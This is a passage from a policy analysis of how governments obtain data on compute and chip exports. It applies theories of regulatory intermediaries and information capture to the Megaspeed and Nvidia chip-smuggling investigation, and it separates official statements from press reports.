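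Most governments have even less information. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that the six big American and Chinese cloud companies had data-centre regions in only 39 countries in 2023, which left roughly 150 governments without one. If a ministry in Ghana wanted to know how much computing power Ghanaian companies rent, it would need billing records held in other countries for most of the answer.

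Governments of small countries still have some ways to get this information. Many countries charge sales tax on digital services bought from abroad, so their tax offices already receive some figures on cloud spending. A ministry that buys cloud services can make usage statistics a condition of the contract. Several small countries could also request the same figures in the same format, which would make it easier for a cloud company to answer and more awkward to refuse. Otherwise they depend on voluntary disclosure or on what the US government chooses to share, as Malaysia found when it asked for the names of its own chip importers.

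### A comparison that would settle more

The response rates don't line up neatly with whether the law required an answer.

| Collection | Whom officials asked | Consequence of not answering | Share that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas utility commission, 2026 | Data-centre companies | None | Under a third |
| Texas water board, 2025 | Data centres | Fine of up to $500 | 17% |
| EU database, 2024 round | Data centres | Varied by country, with little enforcement at first | About 35% |
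| US chip questionnaire, 2021 | Chip producers and buyers | Threat of a compulsory order | Nearly every major producer |
| EIA supplier survey for 2018 | Energy suppliers | Federal penalties | 93% |

Companies answered when they expected real consequences and officials knew which companies to follow up with. A credible threat got more replies from chipmakers than a weak law got from Texan data centres. This gives some support to the case for informal cooperation, but a threat works only if the government has the power to carry it out, and only while the minister remains interested. The chipmakers also left out the answers they least wanted to give. A law with serious penalties could have made those answers harder to withhold, though none of the collections described here tested this for chip sales.

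Nobody can isolate the effect of compulsion by comparing the five collections, because they differ in too many other ways, including the industries they covered and the questions they asked. The EIA could test the effect in its new survey by dividing the 1,400 sites at random, telling 700 that the law required an answer and asking the other 700 to take part voluntarily, with the same form and deadline. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points in the response rate.

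The agency should then compare a sample of answers from both groups with the utilities' meter readings, because a higher response rate helps little if the extra answers are wrong. It would also need readings for sites that didn't reply, to see whether those were the largest users. BIS could run a similar trial using server makers' shipment lists, with surprise inspections instead of meter readings. Its hardest task would be finding companies that aren't on any list.

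## Whether companies shape what governments see

A company can influence which facts government officials notice, when they notice them and what they compare them with, without saying anything false. Two ideas from research on regulation help explain how. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspect of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, can be used to test them.

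### Intermediaries and information capture

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) argues that scholars of regulation should put intermediaries at the centre of their analysis. People usually think of regulation as involving only a regulator that makes the rules and a target that must follow them. Intermediaries work between the two, supplying expertise, helping put rules into practice and monitoring targets, much as Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do.

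Intermediaries also have their own goals. In *Enriching the RIT framework* (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target), the same three scholars emphasise how much depends on who selects the intermediary, and how. For example, financial regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules and so relied on rating agencies to judge how risky a bond was, but the companies that issued the bonds usually chose and paid the agency.

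Researchers use the term "capture" when one party gains improper influence over another. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) notes that earlier studies had examined how targets capture intermediaries and how intermediaries capture regulators. For example, a bond issuer (the target) captures a rating agency (the intermediary) if it gets a better rating by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The agency captures the regulator if officials stop questioning its ratings.

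Nvidia fits this model awkwardly because it is both an intermediary and a target. When it screens a buyer or inspects a data centre, it does work that BIS would otherwise have to do, but BIS also regulates its sales to that buyer. Nvidia knows what to look for, but it stands to lose a customer whenever it reports a problem. BIS also didn't select Nvidia for this work, which Nvidia does because it sells the chips.

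Agencies can also receive too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blamed Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter what companies and other groups send to American agencies. An agency that overlooks an important comment on a proposed rule may lose in court, so it has to deal with everything it receives, and each participant has reason to send too much. Information capture happens when participants gain control over a decision by supplying more material than the agency or their opponents can process. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that some of the legal doctrines responsible for this were meant to bring decisions into the open, but in practice only well-informed insiders can follow the result.

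Wagner was writing about how agencies make rules, so the idea applies less directly to investigations and records of chip sales. But the mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie, and neither do several others that a chipmaker or cloud company could use.

### Influence without false statements

The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose a buyer has 150,000 of a chipmaker's chips, but the chipmaker has records of only 100,000 because server makers sold the rest. If its inspectors find all 100,000, the company can truthfully report that every chip it checked was in place, even though a third of the buyer's chips are unaccounted for. Nvidia's switch from reporting revenue by customers' billing address to reporting it by their headquarters had a similar but smaller effect, because each method leaves out information that the other includes.

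A company can also control what officials see and whom they talk to. Inspectors see only the halls that the company opens to them, and officials who have to send every question through its lawyers don't hear directly from employees such as the warehouse manager. Lawyers can make sure that answers are accurate and don't disclose another customer's secrets, but they also know which answers would hurt the company.

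Whoever designs a data-collection tool decides what it collects. Fleet Intelligence, for example, doesn't record who owns the company that rents a chip, which is reasonable for a maintenance product. But if BIS came to rely on the tool, it might gradually stop asking for information the tool doesn't collect.

Timing matters for chips because a buyer can move servers across a border within days. If a supplier grows suspicious of a buyer in June but doesn't tell officials until December, its report may be truthful but will come too late for them to find the servers.

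Companies' confidentiality claims are often justified, but they limit who can check a figure, as with the secrecy clause that industry obtained in the European Union. In the United States, such claims can also make one agency reluctant to share records with another.

The last method, which Wagner described, is to flood an agency with material. If BIS asked for everything about one buyer and received 2 million documents, an investigator reading 50 an hour would need 40,000 hours, or about 22 working years. Language models have weakened this tactic since 2010 because they can sort all the documents quickly, but investigators still have to know what to look for.

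All of this conduct can be innocent. Showing that a company shaped what officials saw would require evidence that it had, or could easily have got, better information at the time and gave them something less useful.

### Megaspeed from 2024 to June 2025

From June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed bought Nvidia-based equipment worth at least $4.8 billion, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public information about the case comes from official statements, testimony to Congress and news reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources.

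The firmest account of how the inquiry began is a joint statement of November 16, 2026 (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own "proactive monitoring" detected suspicious activity. The departments didn't specify what Commerce had been monitoring. It may have been export filings or customs data, which companies supply themselves, but by this account Commerce didn't need anyone at Nvidia to alert it.

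Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that in late 2024 American authorities sought records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Teter didn't identify the agency. If the request went to Nvidia, somebody at the company knew of official interest in Megaspeed months before Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. A request for records isn't evidence of diversion, and Huang may not have known about it, but the date is relevant to judging how carefully Nvidia had looked for diversion before he spoke.

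That same month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed. Indirect sales included chips that Megaspeed had bought inside other companies' servers, the sales Nvidia knows least about.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, as the joint statement confirms. Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia did so because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to show Nvidia's inspectors some boxes.

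BIS agents also visited Megaspeed that June and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The two departments call this visit an "enforcement action" and say BIS carried it out with Singaporean law enforcement. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes it as a "voluntary" check by BIS on June 24. Singapore's police, who had been investigating Megaspeed since February for possible false declarations about servers, interviewed Alice Huang separately that day and impounded her passport. Until then, the police had not known that the United States was interested in the company.

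Neither government has published what the agents found. The ministry says the servers in its own investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so agents at an office in Singapore would not have seen them. An end-use check is good evidence of where chips are only if inspectors visit the site where the chips are held.

### What Nvidia's own checks found

Nvidia carried out its own inspections and reported on them to officials. Most public information about these inspections comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

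Bloomberg found two problems with what Nvidia had told the US government. Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the second point.

An error of 50,000 chips is large. Malaysian trade records, also reported by Bloomberg, allow a rough comparison because they give both a number and a value for one group of Megaspeed's imports:

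$787 million ÷ 17,544 chips ≈ $45,000 per chip

$4.8 billion ÷ $45,000 ≈ 107,000 chips

At that price, the missing 50,000 would be nearly half of Megaspeed's known purchases. The true share could be lower, because older chips cost less and the count may cover a different period. But if the shortfall was near that size, officials would have learned little about the rest from a successful inspection of every chip on Nvidia's list.

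Bloomberg's finding doesn't show why the count was wrong. Nvidia may not have had the partners' invoices, which would fit with how it loses track of chips after selling them to server makers. Or it may have had the invoices but added them up incorrectly or deliberately left some out.

The 17,544 chips were GB300s, a powerful Blackwell model. Megaspeed imported them in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. An Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the ban had covered all sales and shipments and was still in force, but that Commerce had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components. That exception seems unlikely to cover 17,544 chips. They could have come from a server maker that had bought its chips before the ban, or from a reseller that ignored it. Import records normally don't show when Nvidia sold the chips.

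Nvidia's explanations of the ban are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025 the company told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. This is odd, because Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, unless it meant that the government hadn't required the ban. In about August 2026, according to one unnamed person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Jensen Huang gave a different reason in his testimony about the boxes. Nvidia could have had both reasons, but an official who heard only about the publicity would have had less reason to look for chips.

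Teter reportedly also said in that call that Alice Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. The Singaporean ministry describes her as one of the company's key controllers, and as its chief executive and chairperson at the time of the ministry's investigation. Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. Teter may have believed what he said, and the quotation comes from someone else's memory of the call.

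### The lawyer's email and the move to Justice

Nearly everything reported about the next stage comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that in late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, and asked whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that in August Teter told the BIS agents on the Megaspeed case by email that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

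Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* that the agents then declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. Commerce was later asked to pause its work by the Justice Department, where the case then moved.

According to YAC News, Bloomberg reported that some weeks after Teter's call, someone at Commerce told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The investigators were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce hasn't said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or on what authority, or whether either order slowed the case.

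Agents often talk to a company about a case that involves it. These agents were alarmed because Nvidia had invoked their superior's name, according to a long Times extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought that Kessler's contact with the company broke procedure and could taint the case. People familiar with the incident said the case was moved to the Justice Department to protect it from that risk. If they are right, Teter's email did contribute to the transfer, but the purpose was to keep Nvidia's influence out.

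Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand what the rules required and help stop illegal shipments. John Rizzo, who runs its public-policy communications, said the company had consulted officials to answer their questions. A spokesman for Commerce's BIS said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. A Commerce official said Kessler had not directed the agents to share information with Nvidia. Kessler did not respond to reporters' questions about the instruction.

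The Justice Department at first declined to comment on an ongoing investigation. In the joint statement a week later, the Justice and Commerce departments said that Justice had taken the lead in the criminal case after the June 2025 check, and promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crimes. They also pointed to seventeen people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but didn't specify which reports were wrong or mention Teter's email or a pause.

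This sequence does not prove that the phone call caused the instruction. Sending all contact through one senior official could have protected the agents from further approaches from the company. It could also have slowed them down, since they would have needed Kessler's approval to ask an ordinary follow-up question about an invoice.

### Singapore's complaint

Singapore had trouble getting information from the United States during the same months. Its police needed to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, and they couldn't tell from the companies' declarations in Singapore. So they sought records from Supermicro, which the ministry says "provided limited cooperation". On July 7, 2025, Singaporean officials asked the American authorities to help get the company to cooperate. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and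 the FBI. By November 2026 they had still received "limited information or assistance", according to the ministry.

This complaint is official and on the record, so it is stronger evidence than most of the reports about Teter. But it concerns Supermicro, not Nvidia, and the American side may have had a legitimate reason to hold back. Federal prosecutors were preparing a case against people associated with Supermicro, which they unsealed in March 2026, and may not have wanted to reveal it by pressing the company on another government's behalf.

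In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. It is unclear whether Supermicro's records would have changed the result. During a Singaporean minister's visit to Washington on November 12 and 13, Singapore and the US agreed to continue discussing the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

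### Official action since November 2026

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that suppliers need a licence to sell to. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not state that diversion had occurred. By default, it will refuse applications to supply them.

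Nvidia's private ban thus came 17 months before the public one. Commerce presumably learned of the private ban in between, but another supplier checking the Entity List in October 2025, for example, would not have found Megaspeed on it.

On December 1 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors had sent Nvidia subpoenas, legal orders to produce evidence, in their chip-smuggling investigations. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) adds that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness, not as the focus of the investigations. The subpoenas don't imply that Nvidia had refused to help. Companies sometimes prefer to receive one because it protects them when they hand over records that contain customers' secrets.

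House committees are also examining whether Jensen Huang's acknowledged relationship with Alice Huang put national security at risk, because American officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Jensen Huang testified that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information, had not believed she was a spy and had received no warning about her from the government. The relationship is relevant here only if it affected what Nvidia told officials, and nothing in the joint statement or Singapore's indicates that it did.

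As of December 7, authorities had announced no charges in the Megaspeed investigation. An indictment announced the next day in the Supermicro case links that scheme to Megaspeed, but the defendant it adds is an individual. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that separates official statements from allegations, still lists the claims about the transfer as based only on news reports.

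### How well the case fits

Of the ways companies might shape what governments see, controlling access has the best support, though the evidence is mainly against companies other than Nvidia. Huang testified that Megaspeed discouraged Nvidia's inspectors from opening some of the boxes. According to Singapore's official account, Supermicro gave the country's police little help. An official's reported instruction to clear contact through Kessler also restricted what the agents could learn, but nobody has shown that Nvidia asked for it.

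The case also somewhat supports the idea that a company can shape what governments see through its choice of measure. Nvidia's assurance that everything was in place depended on a list, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that one of Nvidia's counts left out a great many chips. This could have misled officials even if nobody intended it to. Calling it shaping in the stronger sense would require knowing that Nvidia had the right number or could easily have obtained it. Nvidia did have some means of getting the number, since it could have asked its server makers what they had delivered to one customer and withheld their next allocation until they answered.

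There is little evidence on timing. Nvidia seems to have stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records, which looks prompt. The public doesn't know when Nvidia told Commerce about the boxes. If it did in June 2025, BIS could have asked Malaysia for permission to open them. If officials first heard about them at the Senate hearing, they had lost almost a year and a half.

The case isn't evidence that companies use the other methods. Fleet Intelligence wasn't generally available until May 2026, so its design can't have affected what officials saw in 2025. There is no public evidence that Nvidia used confidentiality to keep records from Commerce, and the reported order not to name Megaspeed came from inside the department. No one has accused Nvidia of flooding the investigators with information. The complaint about its count is that it included too few chips, which is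 nearly the opposite of the information overload Wagner describes.

Teter's reported call and email are examples of an older kind of influence, a company's access to senior officials. Such access could affect who investigates and how fast without changing any records. A law requiring Nvidia to report every sale would not prevent this. A network of landmark servers would not prevent it either if the alerts went to an office whose head could tell the staff whom to call.

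The Megaspeed case is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, in which governments see only what companies show them. Commerce says its officials noticed Megaspeed themselves. Malaysian trade records later showed imports that Nvidia's ban should have made unlikely. But Commerce still had to ask Nvidia what it had sold, and it relied at least partly on Nvidia's visits to learn where the chips were.

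### Documents that would settle it

Most of the disputed points concern who knew something and on what date, so ordinary office records could resolve them.

| Document | Who should have it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reply to the May 2025 request, with drafts | Nvidia, Commerce | Whether Nvidia knew its count of partner sales was incomplete |
| Server makers' invoices to Megaspeed | Supermicro and other server makers | The true number of chips |
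| Nvidia's site-visit reports | Nvidia | Which boxes its inspectors couldn't open, and which operators they visited |
| The BIS report on the June 2025 check | Commerce | Whether the agents saw any servers |
| Teter's emails and notes of his calls with Kessler | Nvidia, Commerce | Whether he offered information or sought it |
| The instruction to clear contact through Kessler | Commerce | Who gave it, when and why |
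| Justice's request to pause the inquiry | Commerce, Justice | Whether the aim was to protect the case |
| Sales papers for the November 2025 imports | Megaspeed and its supplier | Who sold the GB300s, and whether the order came before the ban |

The dates would be especially useful. If somebody drafted the instruction before Teter's first call, the call can't have caused it. If Nvidia's files listed the missing 50,000 chips on the day it gave officials its count, the company as a whole could not plausibly have been unaware of them, although the employee who prepared the count might have been.

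Prosecutors may already have some of these papers through their subpoenas, but they rarely publish such material before a trial. Congress may get answers sooner. EconoTimes reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler's superior, is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, amid allegations that his department delayed investigations into illegal chip sales. Attorney General Todd Blanche has denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick.
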